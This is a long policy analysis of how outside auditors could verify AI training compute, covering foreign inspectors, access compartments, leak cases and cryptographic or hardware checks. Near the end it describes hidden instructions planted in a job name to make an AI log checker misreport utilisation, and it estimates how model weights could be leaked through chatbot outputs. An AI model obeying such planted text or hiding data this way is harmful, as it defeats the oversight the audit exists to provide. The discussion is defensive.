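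The White House then reversed its decision. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the *Telegraph* reported on 11 October that American developers could again share models with the institute before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) put the interruption at 17 days in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. By 1 December the institute had tested OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards disabled and published the results in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026). The institute clearly has substantial access to at least one American developer's models again.

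Outsiders still can't tell whether the unpublished US framework for frontier models limits sharing with other governments. The administration reportedly finished it in early August, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In October, Conner listed foreign sharing among the questions it had left open. The October reversal shows that sharing is possible in practice, but the framework might attach conditions or require American testing first.

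These disputes concerned access to models, and compute records could be treated differently. They are still a warning for anyone planning a joint inspection, because the September restriction was apparently only a request, and Anthropic seems to have complied. A British verifier could have a clearance, a willing developer and no export problem, and still lose access after a request from the White House. A paper from the University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate access guarantees with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. A guarantee for compute checks would need to name the records covered and set a notice period for any suspension.

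### An inspector from a rival state

If the United States and China agreed to limit large training runs, a Chinese official might come to check a developer's declaration that a run used 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Export law would not necessarily stop her from reading a table of average utilisation, provided the table contained no listed technology and she did not work for a restricted body such as a military intelligence service. But the developer would be reckless to invite her without first asking the US government, which could impose a licence requirement by letter.

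A Chinese government inspector would have almost no chance of seeing more sensitive material under present US rules. The developer could apply for a licence to show her an export-controlled switch design, but officials would very probably refuse. She can't have a Limited Access Authorization because she represents a foreign government, and the United States has no agreement with China to recognise her Chinese clearance.

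American law does admit international inspectors to nuclear and chemical sites, and several rules smooth their way:

- **License Exception GOV** lets exporters supply the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for official safeguards work, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons for official inspections, without a separate licence each time. The exception names these bodies, and much of its wording concerns the equipment and software they use. An AI inspectorate would not qualify unless the Commerce Department amended it.

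- **Part 810 of the Energy Department's regulations** controls help with foreign nuclear programmes. It gives a general authorization for activities that carry out the safeguards agreement between the United States and the IAEA, so a company doesn't have to seek specific permission for them. The authorization depends on that agreement and covers nuclear assistance only.

- **Section 95.36 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations** goes furthest, because it concerns classified information. The commission can issue a written authorization for a named representative of the IAEA or another international organisation to see classified information relevant to an inspection. The company must then let the inspector see it, and must keep a record of each document released for five years. The inspector needs no American clearance, but the authorization never extends to Restricted Data.

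Section 95.36 is the most useful precedent for compute because it shows that a government can give foreign inspectors access to classified material by approving a specific person, purpose and set of documents, while withholding the most dangerous category. For AI, that category could be model checkpoints. But the section applies only to visits under an established agreement with the US government. The commission has also been rewriting its regulations under a 2025 executive order, so anyone drafting from section 95.36 should check for amendments.

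IAEA inspectors work for an international body, even if some are citizens of rival states. The New START treaty is closer to the Chinese inspector's case because it let American and Russian officials inspect each other's nuclear bases. Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year, with inspectors chosen from lists exchanged in advance. The arrangement was fragile. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

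### Refusing a named inspector

A state can usually accept inspections but reject a particular inspector. Under standard nuclear safeguards agreements, the IAEA needs a state's consent for each inspector it assigns there. If the state objects, the agency proposes someone else. The state can also withdraw its consent later, without proving that the inspector did anything wrong. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the agency can refer them to its board.

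A government can abuse its right to reject inspectors, as Iran did in September 2023 when it withdrew its acceptance of several IAEA inspectors. The IAEA said they made up about a third of its most experienced core group for Iran. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, accepted that Iran's safeguards agreement formally permitted the withdrawal but condemned the way Iran had used it. Rejecting a few inspectors could harm compute inspections in the same way, since few people can read a scheduler log and tell whether it has been altered.

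The Chemical Weapons Convention limits when a state can reject inspectors. A state has 30 days to reject a proposed inspector, and silence counts as acceptance. Once the state receives notice of an inspection, it can't remove an accepted inspector from the inspection team. An AI agreement should copy this rule, because a government could otherwise wait to see who was coming and reject the person most likely to find something.

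Some of these arrangements would work for compute today, while others need a treaty or a new law.

| Feature | What it would take for compute |
|---|---|
| A list of inspectors agreed in advance | A contract, or an informal agreement between governments |
| A right to refuse an inspector, with a replacement | The same, but nobody could penalise repeated refusals without a treaty body |
| Written approval for each set of documents, and a record of what the inspector saw | The developer's own procedures |
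| A category that inspectors never see, such as checkpoints | The same, though it would rule out repeating part of a run |
| A standing export exemption | A new Commerce Department rule, probably after an agreement exists |
| Access to classified information | An agreement with the US government and an official decision to disclose |
| A right to enter a company's data centre | An Act of Congress |
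| Immunity from arrest and search | A treaty, or an agreement backed by law |
| Equivalent access in the other country | An agreement that both governments keep |

The last item is probably the hardest to replace. A developer can write excellent rules for a Chinese visitor, but American officials would have little reason to allow the visit unless an American could inspect a Chinese cluster on similar terms. Negotiations can also take years. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, after more than a decade of talks, and came into force in April 1997.

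### Should foreign nationals be excluded?

The case for excluding foreign nationals is strongest for access to checkpoints and detailed designs. China's 2017 intelligence law requires its citizens and organisations to support state intelligence work, and Chinese officials can threaten an auditor's relatives. Audit teams are also small, so a firm that needs only three people to check a run can probably find three Americans, and the developer avoids months of licensing. According to Just Security, administration officials had considered barring foreign employees at American AI companies from frontier models, until the industry objected.

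Excluding foreign nationals gives less protection than it seems to. Ames, Snowden, Martin and Teixeira were all American citizens, and a foreign service can bribe or blackmail a citizen too. A citizenship rule would also still admit naturalised Americans with close relatives abroad, whom a foreign government could pressure just as it could a foreign national. However, these examples don't show that foreign nationals and citizens pose equal risks.

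The other objection is that American AI depends on people from abroad. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. It also cites a count in which 38% of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences in 2024 had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier.

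An audit firm would lose somewhat fewer candidates than these figures suggest. Many foreign-born researchers are now citizens or permanent residents, whom export law doesn't treat as foreign persons, and "foreign-educated" can include Americans who studied abroad. The figures also cover researchers, while a compute check needs people who understand data centres and logs. But audit firms compete with developers for some of the same engineers and usually can't pay as much. Excluding even a fifth of the candidates could leave a firm without anyone who knows a particular kind of cluster.

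Excluding foreign nationals also makes a finding less credible abroad. If Americans cleared by their own government report that an American company stayed below a threshold, officials in Beijing have little reason to believe them. Allies might doubt the report too, particularly if they can't see the evidence. Chatham House argues that restricting foreign safety institutes weakens the shared evidence countries need in a crisis. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the UK institute could act as an "honest broker" because it belongs to neither AI superpower.

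The British institute may be less neutral than that suggests, since it depends on American companies' goodwill and Britain is a close American ally. A foreign inspector's signature is also weak evidence if the host chose every file she saw. For a foreign government to trust the result, its inspector would have to help choose which logs to sample and be able to redo the calculations. Technical checks that reveal less information may help, but someone that government trusts would still have to examine the equipment.

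Discrimination law gives foreign auditors only partial protection. The federal ban on citizenship discrimination generally doesn't protect people on temporary work visas, though they may still have a claim based on national origin. A firm that hires Canadians on visas but refuses equally qualified Chinese applicants for work on unlisted logs would run a serious legal risk, because export law doesn't require that distinction. It would run less risk if it kept an auditor away from one listed design while her licence application was pending.

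A better rule would restrict particular records, as a technology control plan does. A Chinese employee could then work on the unrestricted logs after passing the same vetting as everyone else. If a foreign government is expected to rely on the result, it should be able to nominate at least one member of the team, with any security objection to the nominee raised before the audit begins.

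## Dividing access among a verification team and containing it

Once a firm has chosen its auditors, it has to decide which records each of them can read. Weapons programmes and intelligence agencies do this with compartments, which are sets of information that only named people can read, whatever clearance others hold. No law requires compartments for AI verification, and the US government generally can't put a developer's own run logs in a classified one. But the developer and the audit firm can adopt most of the procedure by contract.

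### How a government compartment works

The United States has two main kinds of compartment. Sensitive compartmented information concerns intelligence sources and methods, while special access programmes mostly protect weapons and other military technology. Under the 2009 executive order on classification, only a few senior officials can create a special access programme. Unless a statute requires the programme, they must find that the information is exceptionally threatened or vulnerable and that the ordinary rules for its classification level are not enough to protect it.

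An engineer with a Top Secret clearance who joins a secret radar project needs separate approval before she can read its files. Her supervisor nominates her and explains in writing what she would contribute, and a named official approves or refuses the request. If he approves it, a security officer briefs her on what the compartment covers, she signs a further nondisclosure agreement, and her name goes on the access list. Officials call this "reading in". She then works on the files in a room approved for that compartment and leaves her phone outside.

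When a verifier leaves the project, the security officer reads her out. He takes her name off the access list, closes her accounts, cancels her door code and has her sign a statement that she must still keep the project's secrets. Without this step, the list would grow with every change of staff.

A list of who has had access is also useful after a suspected leak. The planners of the D-Day landings kept a list, code-named BIGOT, of people who knew the details of the invasion. In April 1944, German boats attacked a rehearsal off the English coast, and ten officers on the list went missing. Commanders feared that the Germans had captured them. Because they knew which men to look for, they could establish that all ten had died, and they went ahead with the plan. If a developer's cluster layout appeared on the internet, an audit firm with a good list could tell investigators within minutes which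 of its staff had opened it.

### Clean teams and source-code rooms

Companies use compartments too. When two competitors plan to merge, each wants to see the other's prices and costs, but antitrust law forbids them to coordinate before the deal closes. They often appoint a "clean team" of consultants, lawyers and staff who have no part in setting prices. The team reads the raw contracts and might report that combining two warehouse networks would save $40 million. Before the executives see the report, lawyers check that it doesn't reveal any customer's price. If the deal collapses, the team's members may have to stay out of pricing and sales jobs for an agreed period.

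For compute verification, the most useful part of this arrangement is the separation between the people who read the records and the people who use the result. The motives are less comparable, since both merging companies usually want the deal, while a developer may not want the audit.

Source-code rooms come from lawsuits, where the parties are opponents. The federal court in northern California, where many AI developers are based, has a model order for patent cases. The company that owns the code puts it on a computer with no internet connection in a secured room. The other side's lawyers and approved experts can search it and ask for limited paper copies, but can't copy it onto any device. The owner may watch them, but only to make sure nobody copies or transmits the code. An audit contract should put the same limit on the developer's escort.

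Reading a training configuration in a review room doesn't establish that it controlled the run, even if the file is genuine. British reviewers had the same difficulty with telecoms equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. From 2010 Huawei paid for a centre in Banbury where security-cleared staff examined its equipment, including the source code, on the British government's behalf. In 2018 the centre's oversight board said it could give only limited assurance, partly because the staff couldn't confirm that the code they examined was the code running in British networks.

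### An access plan for 30,000 chips

The developer in the running example says that it used 30,000 of its 50,000 chips for 90 days at 40% utilisation, for a total of 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP. An audit firm could check this with eight people:

- **The chip pair** walks through the data centre, counts the chips and compares a sample of serial numbers with the supplier's delivery records.
- **The log pair** reads the scheduler logs and utilisation counters for all 50,000 chips, with numbers in place of the names of unrelated projects.
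- **The configuration pair** reads selected lines of the training configuration in a review room at the developer's office, and leaves with a single page of results.
- **The lead** receives each pair's results and does the multiplication, but never opens a log or a configuration file.
- **The records officer** keeps the access list and checks that the three pairs are looking at the same run.

| Item | Chip pair | Log pair | Configuration pair | Lead | Records officer |
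|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory and link speeds | Reads | – | – | Chip count and model | Serial numbers |
| Scheduler logs and counters | – | Reads | – | Dates and average utilisation | Job and serial numbers, dates |
| Training configuration | – | – | Reads selected lines on site | Number format, amount of recomputation | Job number, file fingerprint |
| Parameter and token counts | – | – | Reads only if the total is close to 10^26 | Total from the model route | – |
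| Checkpoints and switch schematics | – | – | – | – | – |

The firm pairs auditors so that each can check the other's work and nobody is alone with the material. The same table also covers export rules. The Brazilian auditor can join the log pair, and nobody on the team sees the export-controlled switch schematics.

The firm also has to name an approver. This could be a senior partner who isn't on the team, or an official if a regulator ordered the audit. The developer should see the list and be able to object, but it shouldn't decide who needs access to what.

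### What the division gains

To see the gain, assume that each person who reads a record has a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of everyone else. The figure is only for illustration, since nobody has measured the real rate. If all eight people read everything, the chance that a given record leaks is:

1 − 0.99^8 = 7.7%

If only two people read it, the chance is:

1 − 0.99^2 = 2.0%

Dividing access does much less to prevent leaks altogether. Six people still read one sensitive record each, so the chance that at least one record leaks is 1 − 0.99^6, or 5.9%. The main change is that a single leaker can give away less. Any of the eight people in the undivided team could hand over the inventory, the logs and the configuration together. Leaking all three from the divided team would take a leak from each pair, and the chance of that is about 1 in 127,000.

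That last number depends heavily on the assumption that the pairs are independent. If all three pairs save their notes on one file server, and the server has a 1% chance of a break-in, the chance of losing everything is back to about 1%. A firm that divides access among its staff but keeps their files on shared computers gains very little protection against a hacker. It is also poorly protected against a technician who can open every folder, which is how Jack Teixeira reached intelligence reports he had no reason to read.

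### Errors that fall between compartments

Divided teams miss some mistakes that a single reader would catch. Suppose the developer sends the log pair the logs of an earlier trial run, by accident or on purpose. Both the trial and the declared run used 30,000 chips for 90 days, but the trial achieved 40% utilisation and the declared run achieved 45%. The chip pair counts correctly, the log pair averages correctly, and the configuration pair reads the right file. The lead multiplies their results and gets 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The true total is 1.05 × 10^26, which is over the threshold, but nobody on the team could have detected the mistake from the information they were given.

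A mix-up between the chips' 8-bit and 16-bit peak speeds could slip through in the same way.

The Manhattan Project had a more dangerous gap of this kind. Workers at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, didn't know what their product was for, so they didn't realise that storing too much enriched uranium together could start a chain reaction. The physicist Emilio Segrè noticed the problem when he visited from Los Alamos. Richard Feynman, whom Los Alamos sent to help, later recalled saying that the laboratory couldn't take responsibility for safety at the plant unless its staff learned how the material behaved.

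The plan includes a records officer to catch such gaps. She compares job numbers, dates and serial numbers across the three sets of records. These details wouldn't help a rival much. She also compares fingerprints, or hashes, which are short codes calculated from files. Almost any change to a file produces a different code. If the scheduler recorded the configuration file's fingerprint when the run began, she can check, without opening the file, that the configuration pair read the same one. If the scheduler didn't record it, she can at least ask both pairs how many training steps the run took.

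These checks will catch an honest mix-up but are less likely to catch a developer that has altered the job numbers as well as the logs. A firm that suspects this may need people who can read everything. If the lead and the records officer are given that access, each record has four readers and a 3.9% chance of leaking, and the chance that one person leaks all three rises from zero to 2.0%. That added risk seems reasonable when there is evidence of falsification, but not for a routine audit.

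### Evaluators with employee-like access

Safety evaluators have recently argued for much broader access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release misses dangers that arise earlier in development, and that evaluators need the same access as employees. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* adds that evaluators who work inside the company can get deeper access under stronger security controls.

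Developers have begun to try this. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, but Mowshowitz judges in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

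Anthropic also had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Developers that give outsiders broad access to internal information will probably insist on a similar right.

There is some evidence that broad access helps. In an earlier project, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Someone limited to one folder would have had trouble finding them, because attackers look for weaknesses where systems connect.

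Narrow compartments suit a routine compute check much better than a search for dangerous behaviour, because a compute verifier knows beforehand which numbers she needs, while a safety evaluator often can't say what she is looking for until she finds it. A developer that already hosts embedded evaluators might want them to check its compute too. This would save on vetting but give the same few people both the run logs and a close view of the model.

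### RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix

The RUSI taskforce that listed seven types of outside access also rated their risks. In their Access–Risk Matrix, Hurel and colleagues rate a type of access "high" where it is a main route to a particular harm, "medium" where it meaningfully helps an attacker, and "low" where its contribution is indirect or limited. They based the ratings on published research, reported incidents and expert views, and describe them as indicative and open to change.

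Compute infrastructure is the type of access closest to a compute verifier's work. A training configuration shows how the developer built the model, so it fits better under training data. A checkpoint belongs under model internals.

| Risk | Compute infrastructure | Training data | Model internals (read only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | Not rated | High |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | High | Medium |
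| Model manipulation | Medium | Medium | Not rated |
| Bypassing safety controls | Low | Low | Medium |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Accidental exposure | Medium | High | High |
| Credential compromise | High | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence | High | Not rated | Not rated |

The only two risks rated high for compute infrastructure are credential compromise, where an attacker gets hold of an outsider's login, and access persistence, where a login still works after the outsider's job has ended. Both concern the connection to the machines more than the information an auditor reads there. Hurel and colleagues describe infrastructure access as the hardest kind of access to detect and revoke.

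A verifier can avoid most of that danger by never logging in to the cluster. If the developer exports the scheduler logs to a separate computer in a review room, someone who steals the auditor's password can't use it to reach the chips. The medium rating for model theft also becomes less relevant, because it refers to attacks on running machines, such as working out secrets from the side effects of their calculations. The remaining risks are mainly that the exported logs are exposed by accident and that a rival could learn something from them.

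The two people who read the configuration file handle riskier material. Hurel and colleagues rate training data high for capability reconstruction because the methods behind a model are the "blueprint" for building another. This supports letting only two people read the file, and only on the developer's premises.

### Least privilege, time limits, logging and removal

Hurel and colleagues match each risk with technical, procedural and contractual controls. No law makes them binding, and the taskforce designed them for evaluators who have a developer's consent. Most of the controls would also work for a compute audit.

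**Least privilege** means that an account can open only what its owner's task requires. The log pair's accounts would open only scheduler logs for the audited dates. The system has to refuse any other request, because a curious user may find a folder that is merely hidden.

**Time limits** on access should take effect automatically. If the audit lasts 14 days, the accounts should stop working on day 15 unless the approver extends them. A reminder to close them manually is unreliable because the person who receives it may be on holiday.

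**Logging** means recording who opened which file and when, and having someone review the record. If an auditor who usually opens 40 files a day opens 4,000 on a Sunday, someone should ask for an explanation. The developer and the audit firm should each keep a copy of the record, so that neither can alter it unnoticed. The copies should hold only enough detail to reveal misuse, because the developer could use a more detailed record to work out what the auditors suspect.

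To **remove access**, the records officer should go through a checklist that includes passwords, badges, door codes, shared folders and any software keys that let one program log in to another. Software keys are easy to forget. In August 2025 Google reported that hackers had stolen such keys from Salesloft, a chatbot supplier, and used them to copy large amounts of its customers' data. After closing an account, the records officer should try to log in to it to confirm that it is closed.

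Hurel and colleagues make the developer solely responsible for the technical controls, which makes sense because it owns the machines. They also have the developer alone approve need-to-know access, as a defence against capability reconstruction. That is reasonable when a company invites someone to test its model, but in a compute audit it would let the company under suspicion decide which evidence each auditor needs. The audit firm or the regulator should make the final decision instead.

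The contract should also cover the audit firm's own security. Hurel and colleagues suggest that developers assess an evaluator's security before granting access, and that both sides promise to report breaches. A developer could use the assessment to delay an audit, but a certificate from an independent security firm would make this harder.

### Leaks of Mythos Preview and LLaMA

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model it was withholding from general release because of its hacking abilities. It offered the model to about 40 companies to help them find flaws in their software. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since.

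The group reportedly got in through a contractor, using the credentials of a forum member whose employer does evaluation work for Anthropic (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, reports that the group then guessed the model's location from what they knew of Anthropic's past practices, using information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group is not known to have used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating, and The Next Web reports that the company had found no evidence of access beyond the contractor's environment.

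These details come mainly from one anonymous person, though Bloomberg also saw documents, screenshots and a live demonstration. If the details are right, the login was valid but least privilege failed, because someone with permission to use certain Anthropic systems could reach a far more sensitive one by guessing its location. The group reportedly still had access when the story appeared, so either nobody had noticed two weeks of strange activity in the logs or nobody had acted on it.

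David Lindner, the head of security at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. If each of 2,000 people had only a 0.1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would still be 86%. Vetting can't reduce the risk per person enough to offset giving that many people access.

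Developers also leak information themselves. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on AI companies' security, notes that a misconfigured website system at Anthropic had already revealed Mythos Preview's existence in March, and that the company accidentally published Claude Code's source code the same month. A developer that cites the contractor incident as a reason to exclude auditors would have to explain why its own staff are safer.

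The leak of Meta's LLaMA model in 2023 was harder to contain. That February, Meta began sending the model's weights to researchers whose applications it had approved. About a week later, somebody posted the files on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where anyone could download them. In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta to ask how it had assessed the risk.

Hurel and colleagues classify the LLaMA leak as accidental exposure, although whoever posted the files presumably did so deliberately. Meta had approved the people who received the files but kept no control over their copies, so it could not cut off access the way Anthropic could by closing the contractor's account. A compute verifier should therefore read sensitive files on the developer's machines and never take a copy of a checkpoint, even if she signs a strict agreement to delete it.

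### Checks that need fewer readers

If only a machine reads a record, an auditor can't leak it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI computing. Three use technology: security features in the chips, taps on the network, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. Drawing on published research and 18 expert interviews, Baker and colleagues find the human methods closest to ready. They expect that cheats could probably get around the technical methods until there is substantial further research.

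**Re-running part of the job** from a checkpoint would expose less if done on a small cluster that both sides had inspected and physically secured. The cluster would output only whether the result matched the developer's next checkpoint, so no auditor would need to open either checkpoint. Repeating 0.1% of the example run would take 1,000 similar chips a little under three days at 40% utilisation.

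People would still have to inspect the building and the machines, approve the comparison software and choose which stretches to repeat. Someone might also have to read code, because Baker and colleagues warn that a developer could design code or data to fool the test. They list both the trusted clusters and reliable tests for such tricks as unfinished work.

To find out what else the chips were doing, Baker and colleagues would compare the declared work with power readings and with an estimate of how efficiently the cluster could have run. If, judging by the software, the example run should have reached 50% utilisation, the missing ten percentage points could be another 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP of undeclared work or ordinary inefficiency, and researchers don't yet have a dependable way to tell which.

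**Signed hardware records** would largely replace the log pair. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that observes the data going in and out. These processors would combine their records and sign a statement such as "this model was trained with less than *X* total FLOP". The verifier would learn that the run stayed below 10^26 FLOP, but not that the total was 9.3 × 10^25 or that utilisation was 40%. If someone tried to open a case, the device would erase its secret signing key so that the intruder couldn't forge records.

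Auditors would still need the list of chips to confirm that none was missing, and they would have to check that the cases were intact. Experts would have to examine the design and the supply chain, because one hidden flaw could undermine every record. A regulator would still have to decide whether repeated operations count.

Parts of this technology already exist in some AI chips, whose "confidential computing" features encrypt data and can prove which software is running. But Petrie and colleagues noted in April 2025 that these features did not yet work across several chips at once, which a large training run requires. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought developers could design and test one version of the sealed device in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to compromise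 on security.

Sealed devices also create a political risk. Their owners could program them to disable a chip, for example when it misses a regular software update. A government that controlled the updates could then shut down a data centre remotely. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any such action. A verifier that wants only a FLOP total could also ask for devices that cannot switch anything off.

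**Fingerprints of cluster traffic** are the newest of these ideas. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on every data link between a cluster and the outside world. The device calculates a fingerprint of everything that passes and sends only the fingerprints to the verifier, while the developer keeps the original data. Later the verifier can pick some fingerprints at random, and the developer must send the matching data to a secure facility, where machines check it against the declared work. With 3,200 random picks, the verifier has a 96% chance of catching a developer that misreported 0.1% of its records.

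The developer can watch the verifier's link through a passive splitter, a piece of glass that divides the light in a fibre, and confirm that only fingerprints leave. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other built. People must still search the building for hidden connections, and the paper does not cover how to do so.

The design is more useful for showing that the results of secret work haven't left the building than for counting training operations. A developer could train an undeclared model inside and keep it there. It might also smuggle the model out slowly by hiding data in the small random variations of a chatbot's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this leakage at about 0.1 bits per token after checks. At the paper's assumed speed of 2,000 tokens per second for each chip, 30,000 chips could send out a 2-terabyte checkpoint in about a month. Nobody has yet built and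 tested the device. A software simulation handled 39 megabits per second, far below the 100 gigabits per second that a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries. Specialised hardware for similar tasks already runs at the higher speed.

A much simpler substitute is available now. The audit firm can write a short program that reads the scheduler logs and prints one line per day with the number of chips in use and their average utilisation. The developer's engineers read the program to check that it reveals nothing else, then run it in the review room while the log pair watches. The pair sees 90 lines instead of millions, plus a few hundred raw entries chosen at random to test whether the program read genuine logs.

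An AI model could do the same job more flexibly, by looking for odd patterns that nobody had thought to write a check for. Scher and Thiergart suggest using a system that both sides trust. But the developer controls the text the model reads. Hurel and colleagues describe a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that let hidden instructions in an email make it leak private data. A dishonest developer could plant similar instructions in a job name, telling the model to report 40%. The log pair should therefore recalculate a few days by hand, choosing the days only after the model has finished.

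## Reporting a finding that rests on secret evidence

After finishing its calculation, the audit team must tell people outside the review room what it found without showing them the logs. American law doesn't appear to prescribe a form for this report, so the audit contract or a regulator has to. Audit teams could soon face this problem in practice. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord in September that includes independent audits.

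### Four ways to report the same run

Suppose the team confirms that utilisation in the example run was between 38% and 42%, and accounts for later training and the developer's other chips. The total is then below 10^26 FLOP. The team could report this in four ways.

| Form | What the public can check | What a court can check | What a rival developer can check | What it reveals about the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
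| Yes-or-no verdict | Who signed it | The working papers, if it orders the firm to produce them | Who signed it | An upper or lower limit on compute |
| Range with stated confidence | Whether the range fits other public facts | The same papers, and the statistics | Whether the range is plausible for such a cluster | Approximate compute, and often utilisation |
| Public report with a restricted annex | The method, the kinds of record read and any refusals of access | The annex, under a protective order | Whether the method was sound | Whatever the public part contains |
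| Fully classified report | Nothing, perhaps not even that a check took place | The report, unless the government blocks its use | Nothing | Nothing, unless it leaks |

A yes-or-no verdict can reveal more than whether training compute crossed a threshold. If the developer has published its chip count, chip model and dates, a rival can work out from a verdict of "below 10^26" that utilisation was under 42.9%. Verdicts on other thresholds would narrow the range further, so a verifier should answer only for thresholds that appear in law.

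A yes-or-no finding also gives a team no way to report that it couldn't tell. Financial auditors who can't get enough evidence issue a "disclaimer of opinion", and compute verifiers need an equivalent, such as "not established". Without one, a developer that has lost half its logs will press the team for a yes.

The International Atomic Energy Agency publishes a short statement of its yearly safeguards conclusions and gives the detailed report only to member governments. Outsiders have some reason to trust the statement because governments that distrust each other can read the detailed report. A verdict deserves less trust when it comes from a firm that the developer chose and paid, and no one else reads the evidence.

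A range is more informative, but the team has to explain which sources of error it covers. Suppose the 40% figure comes from a sample of logs and has a standard error of one percentage point. The 95% range is then about 38% to 42%, or 8.9 × 10^25 to 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and the chance that utilisation was really above 42.9% is about 0.2%. That calculation assumes the logs are genuine. If the team thinks there is a 5% chance that someone altered them, that is about 25 times the 0.2% chance from sampling error, and a report that gives only "95% confidence" omits it.

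The range can also expose the model's size. If the developer has published its token count, a rival can divide the range by 6 × 1.56 × 10^13 and learn that the model uses between 0.95 and 1.05 trillion parameters per token. The team could publish a wider range, such as 8 × 10^25 to 10^26, which would still answer the legal question but make the rival's estimate less precise.

The public part of a report with a secret annex would give the verdict, the method, every refusal of access and any disagreement within the team. The annex would hold the utilisation figures, log samples and arithmetic for a regulator or judge. The public part can also include a cryptographic hash of the annex, so that a judge who opens the annex later can confirm that nobody has changed it. A very short annex should also contain some random characters, because a rival could otherwise try every plausible utilisation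 figure until the hash matched.

Normally, only a government finding can be fully classified. Full classification may make sense when the finding depends on intelligence about a hidden cluster, but it would prevent the developer's uncleared executives from reading a finding about their own company. Rival developers also couldn't tell whether officials had held everyone to the same standard.

A verdict alone is enough for a run far below the threshold. The example run is within 7% of the threshold, so a public report with an annex is worth the extra work.

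### Review before release

The developer should see the draft first, because a verifier may not realise that a harmless-looking detail is a trade secret. The developer would mark each passage it wants removed and give a reason, and the team could often replace an exact number with a range. A right to redact anything non-public, like the one Anthropic had over METR's assessment, would be too broad. Almost all the evidence for a compute finding is non-public, so a developer could remove the support for an unwelcome conclusion while leaving the conclusion in the report.

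The contract should therefore limit deletions to trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. The report should mark each deletion, and the team should say whether the deletions make the report misleading. The developer can dispute the conclusion, but should do so under its own name. The Government Accountability Office works roughly this way. It normally gives an agency 7 to 30 days to comment on a draft, prints the agency's written comments with the report, and decides for itself whether to change anything.

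Ten working days would probably be enough for a developer to check a short report on one run. If the developer missed the deadline, the team could publish the report.

The report needs a government classification check only if it draws on classified information, an agency commissioned it, or one of its writers has signed a security agreement that requires review. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced such an agreement by letting the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had published without review, although the government did not claim that the book contained classified information.

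An audit team can't safely treat an agency's silence as permission to publish, because publishing classified information can be a crime. In a 1972 case about a former CIA officer, a federal appeals court said the CIA should respond to submissions within 30 days, but former officials have complained of much longer waits. An audit team can avoid some of the delay by asking the reviewing agency to approve three sentences before the work begins: that the run was below the threshold, that it was above it, and that the team couldn't establish which. The team can then publish the sentence that matches its finding immediately, while officials review the rest of the report.

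If officials insist that a finding is classified, a cleared auditor can formally challenge the classification under the 2009 executive order on classification. The agency should reply within 60 days. If it hasn't answered after 120 days, the auditor can appeal to an interagency panel. But the panel's members all come from the executive branch, and the process could easily outlast the public's interest in the training run.

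### How an auditor can lawfully report a false statement

Suppose an auditor discovers that the developer altered its logs and that utilisation was really 45%, which puts the run over the threshold and makes the developer's statement false. Her lawful options depend on whom she works for and whether her evidence is classified.

If a verifier works for a private audit firm and found the evidence in unclassified logs, her main obstacle is the nondisclosure agreement. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects her from liability under trade-secret law if she reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She could therefore take the logs to the Commerce Department or a state attorney general. Knowingly lying to a federal agency about something material is a crime, so a false compute declaration to the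 department should qualify as a violation, though a false claim in a press release might not.

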